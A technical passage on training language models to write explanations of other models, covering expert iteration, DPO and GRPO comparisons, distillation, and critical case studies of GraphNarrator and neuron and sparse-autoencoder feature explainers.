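Selection is likely to favor explanations of the target model's correct predictions over explanations of its mistakes, which a developer may need most. If the classifier labeled a paper on genetic algorithms "Reinforcement Learning", an accurate explanation of the error would do little to help a simulator predict that label, so it would score worse than explanations of correct labels.

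Keeping the top 50 candidates of the whole round guarantees the size of the training set, but it still compares scores across inputs. Keeping the best candidate for each input gives every input the same weight, but when all of an input's candidates are bad, the generator trains on the least bad one.

Most practical filters set a minimum standard and also limit how many candidates they keep per input. *Beyond Human Data* keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem. He et al. keep the best candidate for each feature, but only if its score exceeds a fixed minimum. If no candidate passes for an input, the generator gets no training examples from it in that round. This is usually better than training on explanations that failed, and the input may produce a passing candidate in a later round.

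Choosing the inputs more carefully does not replace a limit on the number of solutions kept for each input. Chaudhry also tried training only on the 73 puzzles that the model had both solved and failed at least once in eight attempts, but easy puzzles still supplied more solutions than hard ones. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with all 100 puzzles. This is close to the variation from rerunning the same evaluation on a different machine, so the restriction did not help but may not have hurt.

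### Combining several scores

Developers who use more than one score can add the scores up or set a minimum for each. A weighted sum gives every candidate a single number, which makes it easy to pick the best one for each input. But the weights mean little unless the scores have the same scale. Restoring ten hidden words might add 10 nats, while the gain from predicting one of seven labels cannot exceed 1.95 nats, so ranking by a plain sum would depend almost entirely on the hidden words. Developers can fix this by subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

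Even then, a high value on one score can make up for a low value on another. The explanation "It was classified as Reinforcement Learning" is extremely short and gives the label away completely, which might outweigh its failure to restore any hidden words. Changing the weights shifts this trade-off but does not remove it. Zhao and colleagues combined two measures of how well a reader could answer questions from the generator's text with a measure of how many names and numbers were correct in the text. Raising the weight of names and numbers from 0.3 to 0.7 improved that measure from 0.228 to 0.241, but lowered the result on questions about the overall meaning from 0.334 to 0.311.

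A minimum on each score prevents this kind of compensation. Pan and colleagues keep a candidate only if it is in the top half of its round on all three of their scores. If the scores are independent, the share that passes is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If half the candidates pass on each of three independent scores, about 12.5% pass on all three, so keeping 50 examples requires about 50 / 0.125 = 400 candidates. A fourth independent score with the same pass rate would double that to 800. If the scores agreed perfectly, half of all candidates would pass and 100 would be enough.

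Explanation scores often conflict, because a longer explanation restores more hidden words but does worse on brevity. Suppose only 15% of candidates are in the top half on both scores, instead of the 25% expected if the scores were independent. If candidates must also be in the top half on a third, independent score, 7.5% pass, so getting 50 examples takes about 670 candidates. If two scores always ranked candidates in opposite orders, none would pass, however many the generator wrote.

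"Top half" is also a relative standard. It rises as the generator improves, so developers don't have to guess a threshold in advance, but half of each batch passes even when the whole batch is poor. Adding a fixed minimum score is an easy safeguard.

### Why filtering and fine-tuning works

Dropping the bad candidates and training on the rest may look like a rule of thumb, but it follows from a standard statistical method called *expectation-maximisation*. *Beyond Human Data* gives the derivation for problem-solving, and it applies to explanations unchanged. Let r(x, e) be a score that is never negative. The aim is to maximise, for each input,

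log Σₑ p(e | x) r(x, e)

where the sum runs over all possible explanations. If r is 1 for explanations that pass the filter and 0 for the others, the sum is simply the probability that a candidate passes.

Nobody can add up a sum over every possible text, so the method works with a lower bound. For any probability distribution q over explanations, Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms) gives

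log Σₑ p(e | x) r(x, e) ≥ Σₑ q(e) log [p(e | x) r(x, e) / q(e)]

The method then raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps:

- **Expectation.** Hold the generator fixed and choose the best q. This is q(e) = p(e | x) r(x, e) / Z, where Z = Σₑ p(e | x) r(x, e). With this choice, the two sides are equal.
- **Maximisation.** Hold q fixed and adjust the generator. Only the term Σₑ q(e) log p(e | x) depends on it, so this step is ordinary maximum-likelihood training on explanations drawn from q.

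To draw from q, developers can sample candidates from the generator and weight each one by its score r. If every score is either 0 or 1, the two steps amount to filtering and fine-tuning. If scores can fall between 0 and 1, developers can keep each candidate with a probability equal to its score.

Suppose the generator has three explanations for the label "Reinforcement Learning". It writes "the abstract describes an agent learning from rewards" 60% of the time, "most of the cited papers have this label" 30% of the time, and "the title contains the word 'policy'" 10% of the time. If only the last two pass the filter, perfect training would change the probabilities to 0%, 75% and 25%. The citation explanation is still three times as likely as the one about "policy", because a yes-or-no filter treats all passing candidates the same.

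Graded scores do distinguish between them. If the three explanations score 0.2, 0.5 and 1, one exact round gives probabilities of 32%, 41% and 27%, and two rounds give 12%, 38% and 50%. After t rounds, each explanation's probability is proportional to its original probability times its score to the power of t. With enough rounds, only the top-scoring explanation remains, so the method loses some variety even when it works as intended.

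Neither step can lower the objective, so each round should do at least as well as the one before. This guarantee assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit, and it covers only the score on the training inputs, not whether the explanations are faithful. In the programming experiments of *Beyond Human Data*, performance on the training problems kept rising, but test performance fell in the second round. The researchers suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems.

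The derivation also shows a problem with a global threshold. Dividing by Z gives every input the same total weight, but a global threshold keeps all passing candidates without this division, so each input counts in proportion to its pass rate. If 16 candidates pass for one paper and one for another, weighting each of the 16 by 1/16 gives the two papers equal weight. A limit per input does roughly the same, with less bookkeeping.

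### How far one round can move the generator

Taking the best of n candidates changes the generator's output distribution by a limited amount. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n selection, the divergence from the sampling model is at most

log n − (n − 1) / n

This is about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 1.2 for n = 8 (2.08 − 0.875) and 3.2 for n = 64.

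To derive the formula, let u be the share of the generator's explanations that score lower than e. Selecting the best of n multiplies the probability of e by n × uⁿ⁻¹, since the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected explanations. Over these explanations, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Ties can only make it smaller.

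Because u is at most 1, no explanation can become more than n times as likely. If one in 1,000 of the generator's explanations credits the word "policy", at most eight in 1,000 will do so after training on the best of eight, unless the generator generalises beyond its training data.

This limit applies to a single round. If the generator matched the selected distribution exactly each time, three rounds of best-of-eight would equal one round of best-of-512, with a divergence of about 5.2 nats. For a yes-or-no filter, the divergence is log(1/Z), where Z is the pass rate. A filter that passes one candidate in eight moves the distribution by 2.1 nats, more than best-of-eight does. This is because the filter keeps nothing from a weak group, while best-of-eight always keeps the strongest candidate.

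### Retraining from the start or continuing

In each new round, developers can fine-tune either the original model or the latest version of the generator. *Beyond Human Data* always fine-tunes the original model, to keep the result from drifting too far from it. The latest generator still produces the candidates, so progress carries over through the training data instead of the weights. In a direct comparison on programming problems, both options did about equally well on the kind of problem used for training, but restarting from the original model did substantially better on a separate benchmark. This is a good reason to restart when training an explanation generator, which has to handle inputs it wasn't trained on.

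Continuing from the previous version of the generator needs less training per round, because it already has most of the skill, but side effects can build up. Zhao and colleagues did this and found that explanations became longer and more repetitive over the rounds. With one target model, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% before the first round to 16% after it and 28% after the fourth. Continuing may not be the cause, since they used preference training rather than plain fine-tuning and did not test restarting.

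Developers must also decide whether to replace the training data each round or add to it. New candidates come from a better generator and have usually passed a higher standard, which favours replacement. Adding to the old data gives a larger and more varied training set, which matters when a round produces only 50 examples. Adding works better if each round restarts training from the initial model, because a generator that continues through five rounds on an accumulating set trains on the first round's explanations five times, and those are probably the worst. If developers keep old candidates, they can apply the current filter to them, without rescoring if they saved the scores.

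Running several rounds seems worthwhile. For mathematics, *Beyond Human Data* compared repeated rounds with a single round that used three times as many samples. The single round reached 40.3% accuracy, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. With unlimited samples and perfect training, a yes-or-no filter would have nothing left to reject after one round. In practice, samples are limited and training is imperfect, and a generator that has improved on easy inputs may start to produce passing candidates for harder ones.

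During fine-tuning, the loss should cover only the explanation and not the prompt, so that the generator does not learn to write seeds. The loss should also include the end-of-text token. Chaudhry left this token out at first, and 36% of the outputs ran on until they hit the length limit.

### Learning from rejected candidates

Filtering throws away most of what the generator writes. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses some of it by training on pairs, each with a better explanation e⁺ and a worse one e⁻ for the same input. Its loss for one pair is

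−log σ(β [log (p(e⁺ | x) / p₀(e⁺ | x)) − log (p(e⁻ | x) / p₀(e⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is a frozen copy of the generator from before training, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the generator stays to the copy. The loss falls when the better explanation gains probability relative to the worse one.

Comparing a better explanation with a worse one can teach the generator a distinction that filtering leaves implicit. To find a worse explanation that still scores well, He et al. choose the best candidate that scores below the top one by a set margin. Comparing "coding syntax" with "the Dart programming language" gives the generator more information about what was wrong than comparing either with nonsense.

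Zhao and colleagues tested whether the rejected candidates matter. They trained one generator with DPO and another by ordinary fine-tuning on only the better explanation from each pair:

| | Overall meaning | Details | Names and numbers | Highly repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning on better explanations | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 | 0.6% |
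| DPO | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 | 4.6% |

The gains in the first two columns are the best evidence that an explanation generator can learn a lot from rejected candidates. But the same language model scored both these measures and the training data, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the generator to that model's scoring. Plain fine-tuning did slightly better on the count of names and numbers, which is computed by a program.

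Repeated filtering and fine-tuning can outperform DPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on mathematics problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, repeated filtering and fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 52.3%, while repeated rounds of DPO reached 48.8%. One possible weakness of DPO, suggested by its formula, is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two explanations. It can therefore fall while the better explanation becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's likelihood falls more.

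### Updating after every batch

Policy-gradient methods also learn from failures, but they sample new candidates throughout training instead of once per round. A common version is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It samples a group of candidates for one input and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight candidates pass, each passing candidate has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the passing candidates more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect.

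When candidates are scored 0 or 1, expert iteration's first small step of fine-tuning on the passing ones moves the generator in the same direction as a basic policy gradient. After that step, expert iteration keeps training on the same candidates even though the generator that wrote them has changed, while a policy-gradient method soon replaces them with new ones.

Published comparisons differ on how much this matters. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, GRPO averaged 56.3%, four points above filtering and fine-tuning. With a correction for the age of the samples and a limit on the size of each update, training on correct solutions alone reached 56.1%. This version learned faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, by which point its outputs had become much less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Most of GRPO's advantage over a basic policy gradient came from ignoring prompts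 for which every answer was wrong.

Chaudhry found a much larger gap. On the 73 counting puzzles, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy, while filtering and fine-tuning reached 66.9%, no better than the untrained model's 67.3%. GRPO also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of puzzles, with both methods using the same number of samples. Three rounds of resampling closed about 30% of the gap on the counting puzzles, or 3.2 of the 10.9 points.

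Differences in set-up explain much of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues resampled constantly and drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's basic version sampled once and trained repeatedly on solutions to at most 100 puzzles. A project that starts with few inputs and runs one or two rounds is closer to Chaudhry's set-up and should expect modest gains. Chaudhry's results come from one type of puzzle and one small model, and the filter didn't limit the number of solutions kept per puzzle, which may have hurt the simpler method's results.

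Both studies used problems with known answers. An explanation score is easier to exploit than a check against a known answer, and a method that raises the score faster will also exploit its weaknesses faster. Expert iteration at least stops between rounds, so developers can read the selected explanations before the generator trains on them. It also needs less access to the model. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a commercial model through OpenAI's API, using only the selected explanations as training examples. GRPO needs scores during training, so slow scoring delays every step.

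Like expert iteration, GRPO depends on what the model already produces some of the time. Given 64 attempts per puzzle, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98% of a sample of 100 puzzles, and the GRPO versions solved about 96%. Training made the model much more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, but did not increase the number of puzzles it could solve within 64.

### Training a generator that does not need the evidence

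At the end of the loop, the generator writes good explanations only when its seed contains the evidence. For the paper classifier, someone would have to compute saliency ratings for every new paper and put them into a long prompt. *Distillation*, training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or a whole pipeline, removes this step. Pan and colleagues fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the explanations that passed the filter during the loop. The student's prompt contains the paper, its neighbours and the label, but no ratings.

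The student takes less compute to run, and its users don't need access to the classifier's internals. A model can also learn more from a stronger model's attempts than from its own. In a mathematics experiment in *Beyond Human Data*, a smaller model improved more when trained on a larger model's solutions than when trained on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

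But the student no longer sees the saliency ratings, so it has to infer what they showed from the paper and the label. This is possible in principle, since the classifier always responds to a given input in the same way. The student would have to learn, for example, that this classifier gives weight to "policy" in titles, and it may have few examples to learn from. Pan and colleagues ran at most ten rounds on any dataset, and keeping 50 explanations per round for ten rounds gives at most 500. Where the student hasn't learned how the classifier behaves, it will probably give reasons that sound right for the label.

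Another problem is that if developers retrained the classifier, the student would keep describing the old version until someone distilled the student again. The original generator could adjust its explanations because new saliency ratings would reflect the change. Developers can check for both problems by computing the ratings for a sample of new papers and comparing the student's explanations with the original generator's.

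## GraphNarrator: explaining a graph classifier

GraphNarrator trains a language model to explain a classifier that works on a network of texts. It uses every part of the loop, from saliency ratings to a distilled student model. *TAGExplainer* (Pan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) described the first version. Pan and colleagues changed the name when they revised the paper for a 2025 conference.

The target model works on a *text-attributed graph*, a network in which every node carries a piece of text. In Cora, a standard example, the nodes are 2,708 computer-science papers, each with its title and abstract, and the 5,429 links are citations. The classifier assigns each paper to one of seven subject areas. A typical graph classifier turns each paper's text into a vector, then mixes in the vectors of the papers linked to it. If it repeats the mixing step, it also picks up information from papers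 two links away, so a paper's label may depend on another paper's abstract.

Pan and colleagues also used two other graphs. DBLP is a larger citation network, with 110,757 papers in 30 subject areas. Book-History contains 41,551 history books from Amazon in 12 categories, such as "Asia", "Europe" and "Military", and links books that customers often buy or view together.

### Writing the graph out as a document

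One of the Cora papers is about hierarchical control structures, and the classifier labeled it "Reinforcement Learning". Its neighbourhood contains twelve other papers, three directly linked to it and nine that are two links away. The generator has to explain the label using these thirteen texts and the connections between them.

GraphNarrator first runs a saliency method on the classifier to score links as well as words and papers. Pan and colleagues designed the system to work with any such method. The scores could serve as an explanation by themselves, but thirteen abstracts with a number for every word are hard to read. *GraphXAIN* (2024), which also turns such scores into prose, notes that non-experts have trouble with the usual technical outputs.

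A language model reads text in sequence, so a program has to convert the graph into a document. It does this in three steps:

1. It builds a tree with the classified paper at the root, the directly linked papers below it and the more distant ones below those. Papers with higher importance scores come first among those that share a parent.
2. It writes the tree out like a report with numbered sections. Node-1 is the first linked paper, and Node-1.1 to Node-1.8 are the papers reached through it. Where a citation does not fit into the tree, the program adds a cross-reference with the importance score of that link.
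3. It puts each word's score in brackets after the word, as in "belief(43.68) networks(17.76)", which comes from another Cora paper.

The researchers also mask the 5% of words with the lowest scores, mostly punctuation and words such as "the". The resulting document keeps the wording, structure and saliency ratings, and becomes the main part of the seed.

### From candidates to a student

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, writes the candidate explanations. Its prompt contains the document, the label and one worked example. The model first has to reconstruct the graph, pick out important words and weigh the neighbouring papers. Then it writes the explanation, with one bullet point for each paper or group of papers.

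A fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, supplies the probabilities for the two gain scores, one for hidden words and one for the label. The third score measures length. In each round, the researchers kept 50 candidates and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them for three passes through the data, using OpenAI's default learning rate and batch size. They ran 10, 5 and 5 rounds on the three datasets. Each round cost about $5 and took about 30 minutes, so all 20 rounds cost roughly $100 and took about ten hours.

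The paper gives two versions of the selection rule. In the main text, a candidate must be in the top half of its round on all three scores. The appendix instead gives the three scores equal weight. These rules can select different candidates, since only a weighted sum lets a high score make up for a low one. Anyone reproducing the system has to guess which rule produced the results, or try both.

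Over the rounds, both gain scores generally rose and the explanations became shorter. When the researchers selected on only one score, that score improved markedly. The loop therefore optimises the scores it selects on, and 50 examples per round are enough to change what GPT-4o-mini writes.

After the last round, the researchers produce the finished explainer by training a student model, Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B, to reproduce the selected explanations. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The student's prompt does not include the numbers in brackets.

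For the paper on control structures, the finished explanation first connects the paper to reinforcement learning and learning algorithms. It then describes Node-1 as work on transfer learning, treats Node-1.1 to Node-1.8 as further context, and calls Node-3 highly relevant because it discusses hierarchies in control systems. It describes Node-2.1 as "relevant but less directly tied to the prediction". The explanation is much easier to read than thirteen abstracts full of numbers, and it combines eight papers in one sentence instead of listing their words.

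### Results on three datasets

Pan and colleagues compared the student with several *zero-shot* language models, which received the graph and the label but no training for the task and no worked example. The table shows the strongest of these, GPT-4o, and the untrained Llama model that the student started from. Simulatability here is the share of labels that a model can infer correctly from the explanation. The next three columns give the gain in guessing hidden words when the researchers hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words by saliency. For length, lower is better.

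| Dataset | Explainer | Simulatability | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% | Length / input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GraphNarrator | 0.97 | 0.418 | 0.290 | 0.227 | 0.315 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.414 | 0.284 | 0.225 | 0.357 |
| | Untrained Llama | 0.78 | 0.335 | 0.278 | 0.199 | 0.600 |
| DBLP | GraphNarrator | 0.95 | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.085 | 0.354 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.142 | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.385 |
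| | Untrained Llama | 0.63 | 0.139 | 0.109 | 0.077 | 0.394 |
| Book-History | GraphNarrator | 0.96 | 0.533 | 0.374 | 0.291 | 0.506 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.456 | 0.313 | 0.240 | 0.768 |
| | Untrained Llama | 0.79 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.281 | 0.735 |

On DBLP, a reader model could infer the label from 63% of Llama's explanations before training and from 95% afterwards. On Cora, the explanations also became about half as long. The trained Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can run, matches or beats GPT-4o on every measure in the table.

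GraphNarrator's lead over GPT-4o varies a lot between datasets. Pan and colleagues report an average lead of 8.2% over the second-best method for the top 10% of words, but the lead is 15% on Book-History, 9% on DBLP and only 1% on Cora. If the values are averages per word in nats, GraphNarrator's explanations make a hidden Cora word about 1.52 times as likely, and GPT-4o's make it about 1.51 times as likely. The paper reports no error bars for these comparisons, so the difference on Cora could easily be noise.

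For the top 20% of words, the untrained Llama model did slightly better than GraphNarrator on DBLP and clearly better on Book-History, where it scored 0.390 against 0.374. One likely reason is that its explanations of the books were almost 50% longer. GraphNarrator's explanations are also long. On Book-History they average half the length of the input, which is a lot to read for someone who wants to know why a book is in the wrong category.

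The researchers attribute GraphNarrator's advantage to its use of the classifier's decision process, which the other language models can't access. This explanation doesn't fit the comparison very well, because the student doesn't see the saliency ratings when it writes either. One baseline, SMV, does use GPT-4o to turn saliency ratings into text, but its gain for the top 10% of words was lower than that of zero-shot GPT-4o on all three datasets. SMV was designed for ordinary text classifiers, which may have hurt its performance on graphs, but its results show that access to the ratings is not enough to raise even the score based on them.

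### The same measures for selection and testing

Every measure in the table closely resembles a score used for selection. The loop selects explanations that help a model restore hidden words, and the test measures how well they do this. The loop also rewards short text and a high probability for the classifier's label, and the test measures the text's length and counts correct guesses of the label. The zero-shot models were not trained on any of these.

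Good results on such a test are still informative, because the student had to carry the improvement over to its own explanations without seeing the ratings. But the test can't show whether the loop's gains came from a weakness in its scores. If text that argues for the label without describing the classifier scored well during selection, it would also score well on the test.

This problem is clearest for simulatability. The explanation of the paper on control structures names its category in the first sentence, so a simulator could copy the answer unless Pan and colleagues masked the label for the test, as they do for the selection score. The untrained Llama model's score of 0.63 on DBLP suggests that guessing wasn't always so easy. Even with the label masked, though, the mentions of Q-learning and delayed rewards would reveal this paper's category.

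### What the ablations leave open

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Pan and colleagues removed each of the three scores in turn on Cora:

| Version | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% | Simulatability | Length / input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.418 | 0.290 | 0.227 | 0.97 | 0.315 |
| Without the hidden-word score | 0.407 | 0.298 | 0.213 | 0.98 | 0.304 |
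| Without the label score | 0.419 | 0.311 | 0.241 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Without the length score | 0.432 | 0.327 | 0.239 | 0.96 | 0.361 |

As expected, removing the label score lowers simulatability to 0.90, below GPT-4o's 0.95, and removing the length score makes explanations longer. The hidden-word score is the one meant to tie the explanations to the classifier's important inputs, and the evidence for it is mixed. Removing it lowers two of the three hidden-word measures but raises the third from 0.290 to 0.298.

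The researchers point out that the three scores compete, so removing one lets the other two improve more. This explains why simulatability rises when the hidden-word score is removed, but not why a hidden-word measure rises too. That rise could simply be random variation, since each round uses so little data. If so, the two decreases, of 0.011 and 0.014, would also be too small to rely on. Removing the length score changes the hidden-word measures at least as much as removing the score designed to improve them.

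The most important ablation would remove expert iteration. The 2024 version has a row for this, but its five values are identical to those for zero-shot GPT-4o on Cora in the main results. GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4o-mini, and as a zero-shot baseline it sees neither saliency ratings nor a worked example. The row therefore doesn't show how GraphNarrator would perform without expert iteration. The 2025 version no longer has such a row, although its text still introduces the comparison.

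A proper comparison would require training a Llama student in the same way on explanations from GPT-4o-mini as it was before round one, given the same prompt and ratings. If that student reached a simulatability of 0.96 on Cora, most of the benefit would come from the prompt and the distillation, whereas a score of only 0.85 would mean that the loop was responsible. The best available evidence for the loop is that the generator's scores rise over the rounds, but these are the same scores used for selection.

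### Ratings by people

Three annotators also rated the explanations, with 50 items for each method. They rated one of the baselines higher than GraphNarrator on Cora. This fits the automatic results, where GraphNarrator and GPT-4o score almost the same on that dataset. A sample of 50 is also small for telling two fluent explainers apart.

A separate human test evaluated the pseudo-labels, again against zero-shot GPT-4o. A higher rating for the pseudo-labels could come from the saliency ratings, the worked example, the difference between the two models or the rounds of training. Isolating the effect of training would require a blind human comparison of the explanations GPT-4o-mini wrote before the first round with those it wrote after the last.

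Such ratings are independent of the selection scores and useful for checking whether the text is clear, but they measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### An outside comparison

Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *From Nodes to Narratives*, used TAGExplainer as a baseline for their own explainer of graph classifiers. Their main measure, *fidelity*, is how often the classifier's label stays the same when they remove every paper in the neighbourhood that the explanation doesn't credit.

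On Cora, TAGExplainer had a fidelity of 78.5%, and its explanations included an average of 1.06 papers. Keeping only the classified paper, without its neighbours, gave 77.5%, so at face value the explanations identified almost nothing useful in the citations. Large explanations also have an advantage on this measure, since keeping a random half of the neighbourhood gave 93.7%.

There are good reasons to doubt that this tested the system's text. An average of 1.06 papers doesn't match the published explanation of the paper on control structures, which credits papers throughout the neighbourhood. Baghershahi and colleagues also list TAGExplainer among the fast methods and say their own differs by writing natural language, although TAGExplainer was built to do that too. They may have run some other part of the pipeline. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against GraphNarrator's explanations.

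Their theoretical objection is more relevant. They argue that a language model can't soundly explain a classifier from its inputs and outputs alone, because a different classifier could give the same labels for different reasons. If one classifier relied on titles and another on citations, but the two gave the same label to every paper in Cora, a zero-shot model would get the same prompt for both and would have to explain them in the same way.

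GraphNarrator's student is in a slightly better position, because a student trained for the title-based classifier could learn to mention titles more often. But it couldn't detect when the classifier did something unusual with a particular paper.

### Explaining a label or defending it

GraphNarrator prompts GPT-4o-mini for an explanation that "justifies the classification result", with the saliency ratings as a guide, but the worked example makes little use of them. It concerns a paper on decision algorithms labeled "Probabilistic Methods", and its explanation attributes the label to the words "probabilistic" and "inference". In the paper's own text, "probabilistic" has a rating of only 2.59, one of the lowest, and "inference" has 6.22. "Present" has the highest rating, 16.50, and "demonstrate" has 14.65.

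The worked example treats the neighbouring papers in the same way. It describes Nodes 2.1 to 2.4 as reinforcing the label because they discuss probabilistic topics, and Nodes 1.1 to 1.6 as contributing less. But the highest-rated word in Nodes 2.1 to 2.4 is "nets", at 3.99, while "witness", part of an algorithm's name in Nodes 1.1 to 1.6, is rated 8.22. Whoever wrote the example evidently chose the evidence by its meaning rather than its rating.

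This was probably a sensible choice for readability, since readers wouldn't find "the abstract contains the word 'present'" a satisfying explanation. But it teaches the generator to look for words that fit the label and present them as the cause. The finished explanation of the paper on control structures ends like the worked example, with the claim that the label is "well-supported by the strong presence of key" terms. This claim is about whether the label is right, although the explanation should describe how the classifier arrived at it.

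The difference is hard to notice when the label is correct. It is harder to ignore in one published example from Book-History, where the classifier put a book on Cambodia under "Europe" even though "Asia" was an option. A developer would want to know why. Perhaps customers often bought the book with books on European history, or its description mentioned France, which ruled Cambodia until 1953.

The explanation "The book discusses French colonial rule, which connects it to European history" could be faithful, if the word "French" caused the classifier's mistake, but it could equally be a rationalization, if the classifier ignored that word and relied on the other books that customers bought. It would probably score well in either case, because it is short and helps a simulator guess "Europe".

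The selection scores also discourage the most useful content an explanation could include here, which is the evidence against the classifier's prediction. From "Most of the text is about Cambodia, which points to Asia, but the linked books are about Europe," a developer can learn that the classifier overruled strong evidence. But the first half of that sentence makes "Europe" harder to guess and adds length, so an explanation that leaves out Asia is more likely to become a pseudo-label. Over several rounds, the generator may learn to make mistakes sound reasonable.

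Rerunning the classifier once without the references to France and once without the linked books would help show whether the sentence about French rule gives the real reason for the prediction or only a plausible justification. Pan and colleagues don't include such a test in their measures, although they have the classifier and could run one on a few hundred mistakes with little effort.

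## Explaining neurons, features and activations

It is easier to rerun the target model during expert iteration when the explanation is of one of the model's internal parts. A researcher can feed a language model any text and read a neuron's activation at every token, so a single run can test an explanation such as "city names". However, of the four systems below, only SAEExplainer runs such a test on every candidate explanation.

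Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. Researchers therefore also explain the features that sparse autoencoders find. These networks approximate a whole activation vector, which usually has several thousand entries, as a weighted sum of directions from a long fixed list:

activation ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N

Each direction v is a feature, and f measures how active it is. For any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. A public list for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 16,384 features, too many for people to describe by hand.

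### A description for every neuron

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model. The vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Transluce, uses a much cheaper generator for the same task. Its prompt contains one worked example and 10 to 20 short texts in which the neuron is most active, with the tokens that most strongly activate it highlighted.

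The explainer model's candidate explanations vary a lot in quality. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a candidate about "stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while another describing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86. To get this variety, the researchers changed the texts and the worked example for each sample. Asking the model to reason step by step before explaining lowered the scores, which the researchers attributed to less varied candidates.

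Choi and colleagues scored descriptions with the same correlation that Bills and colleagues used, but trained a small simulator to predict the activations. They trained the first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to select the best description of each neuron in a new sample, and trained the second version on the selected descriptions.

They then retrained the generator twice:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best ones.
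2. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the target model. The best went into a public database, and those for 8,000 neurons served to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researchers estimated that, after the first step, 50 samples from the retrained model gave descriptions as good as 150 samples from the original did. The second step improved scores much less. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each.

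On 100 neurons, the database descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the generator wrote 25. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions and might have been biased towards them, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a larger model that had no such training. The averages were then 0.38 and 0.34, a smaller gap but still one that chance would not easily explain.

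Both simulators predict activations on 20 top texts and five random ones. Correlation failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues on this kind of mixture. Precision mattered in practice. Choi and colleagues mention "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and say that people who want to steer a model need to know where a neuron is inactive as well as where it is active.

### SAEExplainer: testing candidates on the target model

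SAEExplainer (He et al.) gives its generator no texts, only the feature's direction v, which it has to describe in words. The generator starts as an instruction-tuned version of the target model, so that its activations have the same number of entries as v.

For Gemma-2-9B, the seed was 10,000 labels from Neuronpedia, which GPT-4o-mini had written after reading the texts that activate each feature most. A typical Neuronpedia label for a Llama feature is "instances of the word 'description' or its variations". In each of two rounds, the generator wrote six candidates for each of 5,000 other features. Each candidate's score was the feature's highest activation on four short texts written from that candidate. The researchers then trained the generator with DPO on pairs of better and worse candidates.

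Each round therefore produces up to 120,000 texts. On a single GPU, generating and scoring them took three to four hours with the smaller target models, and the DPO training took about one hour.

The main test, *generative accuracy*, uses 300 features that the generator has not seen. A language model writes ten sentences from each explanation, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature to more than half of its highest recorded activation. The table gives the percentage of sentences that succeed. The middle column shows results for labels written through Neuronpedia by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini.

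| Target model and layer | Default Neuronpedia labels | Claude labels | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

At the first layer tested, the generator's explanations were more than twice as accurate as the labels it started from. This is good evidence that a training loop can improve on its starting labels, although the test resembles the training score, since both involve generating texts from the explanation and checking how the target model responds. He et al. used a different prompt for the test and counted successes out of ten, so a single lucky sentence is not enough to score well.

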